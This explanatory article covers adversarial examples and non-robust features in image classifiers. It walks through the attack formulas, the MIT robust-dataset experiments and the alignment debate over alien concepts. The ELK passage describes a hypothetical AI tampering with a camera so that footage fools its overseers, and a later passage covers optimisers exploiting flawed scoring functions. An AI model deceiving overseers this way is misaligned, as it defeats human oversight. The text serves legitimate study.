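# Non-robust features as evidence that neural networks learn alien concepts

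## Adversarial examples, features and ontologies

Non-robust features are patterns in data that help a neural network predict the correct label for an input, but that stop helping or become misleading when someone changes the input very slightly. In photographs, the change is usually too small for a person to see. Computer scientists have known since about 2013 that such changes can make an accurate image classifier give absurd answers, and for some years they mostly treated these errors as defects in the classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that ordinary image collections contain real, predictive patterns that people do not perceive, and that classifiers use them.

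Some writers on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend) argue that if networks rely on patterns we cannot see, they may also divide the world into concepts unlike ours. This argument combines two fields with different vocabularies, and much of the disagreement is about what "feature" and "concept" mean in each.

### Making an adversarial example

An image classifier is a function that takes the numbers encoding a picture, usually three for each pixel, and returns a score for every label it can assign. The scores depend on the classifier's parameters θ, which are often millions of adjustable numbers. Training uses a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the classifier gives a low score to the correct label y of a picture x. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which measures how much the loss would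 rise if each parameter rose a little, and moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

The same calculation also works on the input. Hold the parameters fixed and treat the pixel values as the adjustable numbers. The gradient, now written ∇ₓL, gives for every pixel value how much a small increase would raise the loss, and so amounts to a set of instructions for spoiling the picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, followed those instructions in a single step, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

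x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The method changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, upwards where an increase raises the loss and downwards where a decrease does. One test used GoogLeNet, a Google classifier, and a photograph of a panda, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The philosopher Cameron Buckner recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. A person sees the same panda in both pictures. The added pattern does not look like a gibbon either, and GoogLeNet labelled the pattern alone "nematode", with low confidence.

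The altered panda is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly to people, so that a model misclassifies it. The attacker can also aim for a particular wrong label. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the formula x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)) for a target label t. This formula lowers the loss for t, whereas the first formula raised the loss for the true label.

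Goodfellow and his colleagues explain why so small a change matters by starting with a simple classifier, which multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the products. If every input number rises by ε where its weight is positive and falls by ε where its weight is negative, the total rises by ε · m · n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 numbers, so with ε = 0.007 the total rises by roughly a thousand times m, although no pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size barely changes the total, because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. The vulnerability is to changes in particular directions, and computing the gradient is a quick way to find them.

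In their smallest demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model, which has one weight per pixel and no hidden layers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered with ε = 0.25, a change that leaves the digits easy for people to read. In such a model, the most damaging change is the pattern of the signs of the weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person would not recognise this pattern as having anything to do with the difference between a 3 and a 7. Since even a model far too simple to have a rich picture of the world can be fooled this way, the existence of adversarial examples is by itself weak evidence of alien concepts.

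Two further observations led people to look for an explanation. First, an adversarial example made for one model often fools others with different designs and training data, which would be odd if each model's errors were accidents specific to that model. Second, the errors seemed to show that the models lacked understanding. Goodfellow and his co-authors concluded that even excellent classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". The word "concepts" thus entered this literature five years before anyone showed that the patterns behind the errors could be useful.

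### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train on altered pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the remedy its standard form, as one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over pictures and their labels, δ is a change to the picture, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually all those that move no pixel value by more than ε. The inner step searches S for the change that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture, which keeps its correct label. The two steps repeat because each adjustment changes the model being attacked.

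For the inner search, Mądry and his co-authors used projected gradient descent, which in effect applies the fast gradient sign method in many short steps and brings the picture back inside S after each one. This search is not guaranteed to find the worst change. When they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, however, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which suggests that it comes close. The protection is partial. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best model for handwritten digits stayed above 89% accuracy, while their model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, reached 46%.

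This process is called adversarial training. A model trained this way is called a robust model, and an ordinarily trained model is called a standard model.

Researchers have to choose S. Mądry and colleagues wanted it to capture perceptual similarity, so they picked changes that people would hardly notice. Adversarial training therefore gives the model information about human eyesight that ordinary training leaves out, namely which differences people ignore.

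Adversarial training also changes a model's input gradients. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) displayed the input gradients of standard and robust models as images, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The gradients of standard models looked like noise, while those of robust models followed edges and other visible parts of the object. When they let an attacker make much larger changes, the altered images for robust models often looked like members of another class, whereas those for standard models looked like noisy versions of the original. Researchers now call this property perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that the pixel changes that most affect the model's output look meaningful to people. Tsipras and colleagues described their experiments as only exploratory, but the contrast became the second of the two findings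 on which the alien-concepts argument is based.

### What counts as a feature

In ordinary speech, the features of a cat are its ears, whiskers and tail, but machine learning defines the word far more broadly. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a real number. A function that measures how furry a picture looks is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of ten thousand scattered pixels, even though no language has a word for it. They point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

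They state their definitions for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to each input:

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

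The set Δ(x) contains the allowed changes to x, as S did above, and "inf" means that the most damaging of these changes is used. A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. "Robust feature" and "non-robust feature" usually refer to features that are useful in the ordinary sense and that do or do not survive the attack.

An artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues illustrates the definitions. Each input consists of one number x₁, which equals the label with probability 0.95 and its opposite otherwise, and many weak numbers, each drawn from a bell curve whose centre is shifted very slightly towards the label. With 10,000 weak numbers and a shift of 0.03, x₁ has a usefulness of 0.9 and each weak number only 0.03. Yet the average of the weak numbers has the right sign more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for x₁. If an adversary then moves every number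 by 0.06, the usefulness of x₁ drops to 0.84 and that of each weak number to −0.03, and the average has the right sign less than 1% of the time.

Ordinary training rewards the model for using the weak numbers, because they make it more accurate. Adversarial training makes those numbers useless, so the model goes back to relying on x₁ and loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Ilyas and his co-authors argue that real photographs resemble this task. In their best-known experiment, they trained a classifier on pictures whose labels all looked wrong to people, and it still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

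These definitions involve people only through the choice of Δ. A non-robust feature can therefore be easy for people to understand, although the literature often uses "non-robust" as if it meant "incomprehensible to humans", and Buckner glosses the term that way. Suppose that the photographs of one class were brighter on average than those of the other by an amount too slight to see. Average brightness would be a useful non-robust feature, and anyone could name it. A feature can also survive every small change and still correspond to nothing that a person would pick out. If an invisible change reverses a feature, we can conclude only that people do not go by that feature when they look at the picture.

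Ilyas and his co-authors acknowledge that their definition of non-robust features also includes features that merely combine a robust, useful signal with useless noise. They rely on their experiments to rule out that reading. They also acknowledge that some adversarial examples may have other causes. The matter is still disputed, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to networks packing more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions.

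### Concepts, ontologies and the gap between them

A concept, in the sense that matters for alignment, is whatever a person or a model uses to group things together and reason about the group. It differs from the cues used to recognise a member. A birdwatcher may identify a chiffchaff by its song alone, but her concept of the bird includes more than the song, because she also expects it to have a nest, a diet and a winter range. Two people can share a concept while using different cues. Non-robust features appear to be cues, and whether they reveal anything about concepts is one of the main points in dispute.

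An ontology is the set of concepts in which a person or a model represents the world. Two ontologies can differ without much harm if translating between them is easy. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that records what is at every point in space, while its owners only want to know whether their diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. A simple search through the points translates the model's concepts into the owners'. An ontology gap exists when the mismatch makes translation difficult or impossible.

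The same three authors describe the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by choosing plans whose predicted camera footage looks good to people. Some plans would achieve this by tampering with the camera. The model that predicts the footage must then carry information about the tampering, and ELK is the problem of getting the model to report that information rather than what a person watching the footage would believe.

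The natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the world's structure favours certain low-dimensional summaries and that many kinds of mind will learn them, offers a reason for optimism. For instance, predicting how a box of gas will affect its surroundings requires its temperature, pressure and volume, but hardly ever the position of a particular molecule, so a mind of almost any design would benefit from learning this.

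Alignment researchers care about this because people and AI systems need shared terms for both instructions and answers. The tutorial *ontology identification* deals with the problem of giving a goal to an advanced system whose representation of the world may later change in ways its developers did not foresee. If programmers define "diamond" in terms of carbon atoms, and treat those atoms as basic, it is unclear what the goal refers to once the system has discovered nuclear physics and represents the world through smaller particles. The same problem arises in reverse when the system has to give honest answers. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of its work on ELK, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. If no such map exists for the things people care about, a system could be honest and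 still be unable to answer in terms people understand.

Researchers disagree about whether non-robust features, together with the contrast between the gradients of standard and robust models, show that neural networks represent the world in concepts that people could not translate into their own. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the alignment forum LessWrong, raises the worry that machines meant to recognise birds may have learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace". Researchers who favour the natural abstraction hypothesis expect capable models to arrive at much the same concepts as people, even if image classifiers exploit odd cues. Critics of the inference reply that the experiments concern the cues networks use and do not settle what concepts they have. Buckner also raises the possibility that some of these cues are artefacts of deep learning, comparable to lens flare in a photograph.

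## The experiments behind the claim

All sides of the dispute start from a few experiments that one research group at MIT published in 2018 and 2019. The group worked with image classifiers common at the time, mostly ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. The photographs came mainly from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which has larger pictures. The group made Restricted ImageNet by merging 203 categories from the much bigger ImageNet collection into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

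In most of these experiments, Ilyas and colleagues limited the total size of the change to a picture but let the attacker divide it freely among the pixels. They measured total size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and set the limit ε at 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. At either limit, a change spread evenly over the whole picture moves each pixel value by only about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

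### Moving robustness from a model into a training set

Ilyas and his co-authors first asked whether adversarial vulnerability comes from the way researchers train networks or from the pictures they use. They kept ordinary training and changed the pictures, aiming for a training set in which only robust features predicted the label. Nobody has a list of the non-robust features in a photograph, so the group could not delete them directly and used a robust model as a filter instead.

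The filter works on the model's representation of a picture, which is the list of numbers in its second-to-last layer. The last layer only multiplies these numbers by weights and adds them up to score each class. In the group's terms, the numbers are therefore the features that the classifier uses. The construction has four steps:

1. Train a robust model, and write g(x) for its representation of a picture x.
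2. Take a training picture x with label y, and pick another training picture x₀ at random, whatever its label.
3. Starting from x₀, adjust the pixels in 1,000 small steps to make the distance ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ as small as possible, where x′ is the adjusted picture.
4. Store x′ with the label y, and do the same for every other training picture.

The random start removes the unwanted features. Features that the robust model ignores should stay roughly as they were in x₀, and since x₀ is unrelated to the label y, they no longer predict it. The group acknowledged that this is an assumption, because adjusting the pixels could also change the ignored features.

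They called the result the robust dataset. As a control, they made a non-robust dataset the same way, but with a standard model as the filter. They trained new classifiers on each dataset in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with and without adversarial perturbations.

| Training pictures | Training method | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attack with ε = 0.25 | Accuracy, attack with ε = 0.5 |
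|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust dataset | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the original pictures almost always fails under the weaker attack. One trained the same way on the robust dataset withstands this attack nearly half the time, although its training included no attacked pictures. To check that the robustness was real, the group tried stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps and a different loss function, and accuracy levelled off at about 48%. As a control, the group repeated the procedure with a standard model as the filter, and this gave no robustness. That rules out the possibility that the construction itself makes classifiers robust, for instance by blurring the pictures.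 The results were also the same when the new classifier had a different design from the filter, which counts against the idea that the altered pictures merely carry a coded copy of the first model's parameters.

Much of the robustness is nevertheless lost. At ε = 0.25, the new classifier's robust accuracy was 77% on the altered pictures it had trained on, 62% on new pictures altered in the same way, and 48% on ordinary test pictures. Part of the loss is therefore the usual drop from training pictures to new ones, and part comes from the difference between altered and natural photographs.

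The robust dataset shows that the choice of training images can determine whether a classifier is fragile or fairly robust. It does not show that a classifier can become robust without information about people, because the researchers filtered the images with a robust model whose training had already used a set of changes they chose because people overlook them.

Pictures in the non-robust dataset tend to resemble the random starting picture x₀, so most of their labels look wrong to a person. A classifier trained on them still labelled 87.68% of ordinary test pictures correctly. However, the construction did not limit how much x₀ could change, so some visible trace of the original labelled picture could have survived. Ilyas and his co-authors therefore built two more datasets with changes too small to see.

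### Learning from labels that look wrong

To build these datasets, the group first trained a standard classifier on the original data. They then gave every training picture a new label t and made an adversarial example for that label, using 100 steps of projected gradient descent, the repeated search described earlier, to find a change within the limit ε that lowered the classifier's loss for t. They put the altered picture in the new training set with t as its label. A person sees a dog labelled "frog", because only a change too small to notice connects the picture with frogs.

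The group chose t differently for the two datasets. In the random-label dataset, t was equally likely to be any class. In the fixed-rule dataset, t was always the next class on the list after the true one, and the last class was followed by the first, so every dog received the same wrong label. The group then trained classifiers from scratch and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

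| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label dataset | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-rule dataset | 43.7% | 64.4% |

On CIFAR-10, both results are far above the 10% expected from guessing. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of its 203 categories are dogs. If the test pictures are spread evenly over the categories, a classifier that always answered "dog" would be right about 58% of the time. But the training labels gave a classifier no reason to do this, since the group drew them evenly from all nine classes in one dataset and relabeled every dog as another class in the other.

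These results count against a common earlier view that adversarial examples exploit accidents in a particular classifier. The same six researchers explain why in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), their reply to comments on the work. If a classifier had accidentally put a large weight on a feature that doesn't help to classify real photographs, an attacker could exploit that feature, and the altered pictures would contain plenty of it. A new classifier trained on those pictures would learn to rely on it too, and would do no better than chance on real photographs. The new classifiers in the experiments did much better than chance, so at least some of the changes must have involved features that help to classify real photographs.

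A network trained on the random-label dataset might learn from robust features alone, a possibility that the fixed-rule dataset rules out. For example, a robust feature might equal 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Before the attack, random labels have no connection with this feature. But an attack of size 0.1 towards "cat" can raise it from −1 to −0.9 for a dog, and an attack towards "dog" can lower it from 1 to 0.9 for a cat. On average the feature now agrees very slightly with the new labels, and a network might learn from that. Gabriel Goh, one of the commentators, found that such leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy.

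Leakage cannot explain the result for the fixed-rule dataset, because the robust features still strongly indicate the true class even after a shift of 0.1. A network that relied on them would learn to answer "frog" when it saw a dog, and it would be wrong on nearly every ordinary test picture. The same argument applies to the possibility that a non-robust feature is just a robust, useful signal mixed with useless noise. The attack would then alter only the noise, the useful signal would stay paired with the wrong label, and the new classifier would again fail.

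Ilyas and his co-authors also measured how much the new classifiers relied on what people see. They relabelled the CIFAR-10 test pictures by the fixed rule, so that calling a dog a "frog" counted as correct. The classifier trained on the fixed-rule dataset agreed with these shifted labels on 16.2% of pictures and with the true labels on 43.7%. Both the visible class and the invisible change had predicted the labels in training, so the network could have learned from either, but it mostly learned from the invisible change.

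The result was the opposite when the group used a robust model to make the changes. Small changes hardly affect such a model's predictions, so they add little that could connect a picture with its new label. A classifier trained on the resulting fixed-rule dataset scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, because it learned the visible classes and gave them the shifted labels. With random labels, a classifier trained on the robust model's changes reached 25.2% accuracy, still above chance, which is consistent with the idea that some visible information can leak into a random-label dataset.

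The group also tested the classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers built to check whether years of tuning had fitted classifiers to the original one. The classifier trained on random labels scored 55% and the one trained on the fixed rule scored 44%, so such tuning does not explain their accuracy.

The experiments show that small adversarial changes can carry information about real photographs, but not that every adversarial example works this way. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that are only errors of one classifier. The group agreed and said that it had never meant to claim otherwise. It also said that a network design will not necessarily learn the patterns just because they are in the data.

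### Transfer between architectures

If non-robust features are real patterns in photographs, then networks that differ in design should often learn the same ones. That would explain why an adversarial example made for one network so often fools another. To test this, Ilyas and his co-authors trained networks of five different designs on a fixed-rule dataset made with a ResNet-50, and measured how well each did on ordinary test pictures. Separately, they trained a network of each design on the original data and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it.

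The architectures that learned most from the ResNet-50's changes were also the ones that its adversarial examples fooled most often. The relationship also held when the group counted only attacks that produced the wrong label the attacker wanted. Nakkiran designed adversarial examples that would not transfer to other networks, and new classifiers could not learn from them either. In its reply, the group added this case to its graph and found that it lay close to the trend.

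Five architectures are too few to establish a general law, but the result suggests that different networks share these cues, which people do not notice. This matters for the argument about alien concepts because a quirk found in only one network would be weak evidence of how neural networks in general represent the world.

### Why accurate classifiers use weak patterns

The artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues, with its one strong number and 10,000 weak ones, shows why ordinary training would lead a network to patterns like these. Each weak number has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. The chance that a single weak number has the same sign as the label is

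Φ(0.03) ≈ 51.2%

which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Averaging 10,000 of them leaves the mean at 0.03 but divides the standard deviation by √10,000 = 100, so that it falls to 0.01. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero, and the chance that the average has the right sign is

Φ(0.03 / 0.01) = Φ(3) ≈ 99.87%

When the adversary shifts every number by 0.06 against the label, the expected value of the average moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and the chance that the average is right drops to Φ(−3), or about 0.13%. The strong number keeps its sign, so it is still right 95% of the time.

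Tsipras and his co-authors proved that no classifier can do very well on both ordinary and attacked inputs. If a classifier makes errors on a fraction δ of ordinary inputs, and the strong number is right with probability p, then the accuracy under this attack is at most

(p / (1 − p)) · δ

With p = 0.95, the bound is 19δ, so a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones, and one that is right on 96% of ordinary inputs, at most 76%.

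The factor of 19 comes from the cases in which the strong number and the weak numbers disagree. On ordinary inputs they disagree about 5% of the time, and the weak numbers are then almost always right. The attack makes the weak numbers look exactly as if they came from the other class, so they disagree with the strong number about 95% of the time, and the strong number is right whenever they do. The classifier cannot distinguish an ordinary disagreement from one caused by the attack. If it follows the weak numbers when they disagree with the strong one, it loses 19 times as much accuracy on attacked inputs as it gains on ordinary ones.

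More data would not help, because the trade-off lies in the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues also showed that the training method determines which cues a classifier uses, at least for a common type of linear classifier and a slightly larger mean of 0.04. After ordinary training, the classifier was more than 99% accurate, but its accuracy fell below 1% under attack. After adversarial training, it gave the weak numbers no weight and was right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

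This task is easy to understand. The weak numbers carry information about the same two classes as the strong number, and a person with a calculator could average them. A classifier can therefore depend on cues that nobody would notice individually and still sort things into exactly the categories people intended.

In a simple test case, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that were very weakly correlated with the label, whereas the robust classifier gave no weight to pixels below a certain level of correlation. Some of the weak correlations may have arisen by chance in the sample, and a standard classifier uses such correlations along with the real patterns.

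On harder data, training for robustness also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. When the group trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against an adversary that could change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 steps, ordinary accuracy fell from 92.2% to 79.6%, while accuracy under attack rose from zero to 41.9%. With very small training sets, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, especially for handwritten digits, but the drop appeared as the amount of data grew.

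### Gradients that follow visible edges

The other finding behind the alien-concepts argument, that robust models have perceptually aligned gradients, comes from the same 2018 paper. Researchers had previously needed elaborate processing to get recognisable pictures from the gradients of standard networks. Tsipras and his co-authors got them from robust networks without such processing, for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet.

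A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so the group also followed it much further to produce the altered pictures. With robust models, these often looked like members of another class. The group raised the limit on the total change from 1 in training to 40 for Restricted ImageNet, and from about 0.3 to 4.7 for CIFAR-10. When they gradually blended the original into the altered picture made with a robust model, the stages in between also looked plausible.

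Some supposed defences against attack work only because they make the gradient useless to an attacker, and a better attack defeats them. These larger changes indicate that the robust models did not work this way, because following their gradients led to recognisable pictures of another class.

Tsipras and his co-authors judged the gradients by eye and gave no numerical measure of how well they matched human perception. Few people who see the pictures side by side would dispute the difference, but the pictures don't show what causes it.

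Ilyas and his co-authors proposed a partial explanation in 2019, using a case simple enough to calculate exactly. The inputs of two classes form bell-shaped clouds centred at μ and −μ, with the same spread Σ, a matrix that describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The best classifier uses the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so its gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ. A person would probably notice the difference between the class centres, which points along μ. The two directions can be very different because Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the inputs vary little.

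For example, let μ = (1, 0.1), with a variance of 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. Then Σ⁻¹μ = (1, 10). The gradient points almost entirely in the second direction, although the classes differ ten times as much in the first, and it makes an angle of about 79 degrees with the line between the centres. The group showed that adversarial training replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

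where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the strength of the adversary. This acts as if the inputs varied more in every direction, and it matters most where they vary least. If 1/λ is 0.1, the angle in the example shrinks to about 35 degrees. The general theorem says that, for the least favourable position of the centres, the robust classifier's gradient lies closer to the line between them than the standard classifier's does.

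In this simplified case, statistics alone produce a gradient that seems to have little to do with the visible difference between the classes. Both classifiers separate the same two clouds and differ only in how much weight they give to small but reliable differences. Real networks are far more complicated, and later researchers have offered other explanations for their gradients.

### Matching one picture's representation with another's

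The question about concepts is about what happens inside a classifier, whereas gradients concern its output. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) came closer to that question in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* by studying the second-to-last layer directly. They trained standard and robust ResNet-50 models on Restricted ImageNet and on the full ImageNet. The robust models were less accurate on ordinary pictures, scoring 57.9% against the standard models' 76.1% on the full ImageNet and 92.4% against 98.0% on Restricted ImageNet.

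Their main experiment used the same kind of search that was used to build the robust dataset. They took two unrelated photographs and adjusted the pixels of one until its representation was as close as possible to the other's. If a representation recorded what people notice in a picture, two pictures with nearly the same representation should look alike.

In standard models, two images can have similar representations without looking alike. When a photograph was adjusted until its representation closely matched that of another photograph, it looked almost unchanged. In robust models, the same kind of adjustment made the photograph resemble the other one. This happened with different starting photographs, and also when the search started from random noise.

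Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether this result follows trivially from adversarial training, which is designed to make a model insensitive to small changes. They limited how far the adjusted picture could move from its starting point. With a standard model, they could match the target representation while staying close to the starting picture, but with a robust model, a close match required changes much larger than those used in training. Adversarial training had therefore also affected how the model responded to these larger changes. The method even worked for photographs from classes that the robust model had never trained on, which suggests that its representation captures fairly general visual properties.

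The group then picked individual numbers in the representation and, starting from a picture or from noise, adjusted the pixels to make each number as large as possible. Standard models gave patterns that meant nothing to a viewer, while robust models gave recognisable ones, such as stripes or red limbs, and the same number produced the same pattern from different starting points. For the numbers that the group displayed, the pattern also appeared in the test photographs that raised the number most. Engstrom and his co-authors did not steer the search towards natural-looking pictures. Earlier researchers had done so to get attractive images from standard models, but that makes it hard to know how much of the image comes from the model and how much from the steering.

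The matched pairs are the most direct evidence in these papers that a standard network's internal measure of similarity differs from ours, but they were built to expose that difference. Using a search to find a photograph that the network represents as something else does not show how it arranges the photographs it normally processes, and on those the standard models were the more accurate ones.

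### What the researchers concluded about people and models

In 2018 Tsipras and his co-authors at MIT attributed the recognisable gradients to the choice of allowed changes, which makes a robust model insensitive to some of the same changes as human vision. They also suggested that people may do worse than machines on some image tests partly because machines use fragile features that people do not respond to.

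In 2019 Ilyas and his co-authors went further and called adversarial examples "a fundamentally human phenomenon". They argued that the model's label for the altered panda counts as an error because people have decided that pictures that look the same to them should get the same label. Without that human standard of similarity, nothing would set non-robust features apart from other useful ones.

They concluded that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, any explanation of its behavior that makes sense to people must leave some of those features out. In their view, researchers who want explanations that are both understandable and complete must build human assumptions into the training itself. Engstrom and colleagues described adversarial training as a way of imposing a "human prior" on the features a model can learn.

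They also wrote that standard networks seem to use features very different from those that people use "or even recognize". The experiments show that the networks respond to patterns that people overlook in photographs, which supports the first part of this claim. The second part has less support, because the group did not test whether people could learn to recognise those patterns with suitable tools or training. The papers also did not argue that a standard network groups animals or objects into categories that people could not understand.

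Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues wrote in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review of the field, that the internal representations of robust models are "seemingly closer to our human intuitions". They said this more hopeful conclusion had yet to be confirmed, although many researchers were already building on it.

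## The case that neural networks learn alien concepts

The MIT researchers wrote about features. Several writers on AI alignment have since treated the same kind of finding as evidence about concepts, and about systems far more capable than an image classifier. They seldom set the argument out in full, but a version pieced together from their writings has five steps:

1. Photographs contain patterns that predict what is in them but that people cannot see.
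2. Networks trained in the ordinary way rely on these patterns.
3. The set of pictures that a network labels "cat" therefore differs from the set that people would call cats.
4. A network that groups things differently from us has different concepts.
5. More capable systems that learn in a similar way may also have concepts unlike ours, including concepts on which people's safety depends.

The experiments support the first two steps directly, since networks that had trained on dogs labelled "frog" went on to recognise ordinary frogs.

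There is also good evidence that the network's set of cats differs from the human set over more than a few strange pictures. An attack with ε = 0.5 reduced a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0.0%, so practically every test photograph had a misclassified picture within that small distance. The network's set of cats therefore has gaps next to almost every ordinary cat picture. Adversarial examples also transfer between networks of different designs, so different networks share some of these gaps.

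Moving from sets to concepts is harder. The best evidence is the matched photographs of Engstrom and his co-authors, pairs that look nothing alike but have nearly the same internal representation in a standard network. That is a deeper difference from human vision than a mistaken label. But a concept is also used in reasoning, and a classifier does no reasoning about cats beyond labeling them.

People who hold the view don't need the word "concept" here. If a future system were told to protect people, its safety would depend on which things it treated as people. A system that counted some convincing dummies as people, and left out some real people, would be dangerous whether we said it had a different concept or applied the right one badly.

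### Weird squiggles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, predicted that mismatches of this kind would persist in a 2018 comment on a summary of Paul Christiano's research agenda. Zack Davis quotes the comment at length in his 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Yudkowsky's prediction concerned networks trained to reproduce a human ability from examples that people have labelled. He expected gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that trains a network, to find functions that match the behaviour people want on ordinary inputs but have "weird squiggles" elsewhere, like those that adversarial examples expose in image classifiers. At these points, an input would look typical of the training data, but the system would not treat it as people intended.

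Yudkowsky saw no easy way to remove the squiggles, and thought that no amount of computing power people could obtain would do it. A much more powerful optimisation method might follow the outline exactly, but we could not assume it was neutral, as we can with gradient descent. He also did not expect Ian Goodfellow, whose fast gradient sign method produced the altered panda, to have a competitive way to train networks without squiggles by the time anyone tried to build general AI. He said he would recommend giving Goodfellow a billion dollars if Goodfellow thought he could use it productively.

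Christiano guessed in reply that a network needs more capacity (roughly, more adjustable parameters), and therefore more data, to classify every slightly altered photograph correctly than to classify most photographs correctly. He thought that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably make a network robust. He then asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

The guess about capacity is plausible for a geometric reason. A standard classifier has to separate points, one for each photograph, while a robust classifier has to separate the whole regions of allowed changes around those points. Davis notes that this makes the boundary between classes much more complicated and generally requires a larger network.

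A reader of Davis's essay doubted whether adversarial training could be set up outside image classification. It requires a set of allowed changes and a correct label for every altered input. Researchers can assume that a photograph keeps its label if its pixels barely change, but nobody has a comparable rule for the situations that a powerful AI system might bring about. Asking people to judge each situation would be slow and expensive, and people may be vulnerable to adversarial examples too.

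Davis says a bird classifier with squiggles has learned a set that "includes a lot of obvious non-birds and excludes a lot of obvious birds". He also discusses a case where such a set arises without hidden patterns in the data. Justin Gilmer and co-authors generated points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. They trained a network to tell which sphere a point came from. Because of the network's design, its boundary between the classes was always an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere.

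After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new ones. Yet most axes of its ellipsoidal decision boundary had the wrong length, so the boundary lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one in those directions. In many dimensions, a random point's distance from the centre is spread over all the axes, and the errors from axes that are too long and too short cancel. The network misclassifies a point only when an unusually large share of its distance lies along axes that are all too long or all too short, and random sampling practically never produces such a point.

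A person could guess from far fewer than a million points that each lies exactly 1 or 1.3 from the centre. The spheres show that a network's categories can differ from the intended ones even when it scores perfectly on a very large test. They also show that squiggles don't always come from patterns invisible to people, since this network had simply learned the right rule inexactly.

Davis thinks such errors matter for alignment because a function that judges plans correctly almost all the time becomes unsafe when a system uses it to search an enormous number of plans for the best one. The search favours plans that the function overrates. He accepts that modern networks have made it less likely that developers will leave out some essential part of what people value, which was an older fear. Image generators, for example, include nostrils when they produce faces.

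For example, suppose the function wrongly gives the top score to one bad plan in a million. Someone who tried a few plans at random would almost certainly not find one. A search through 10 million plans would find about ten, all at the top of the list. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue on LessWrong, the character Doomimir predicts that squiggles of this kind will kill people once a powerful system optimises over them.

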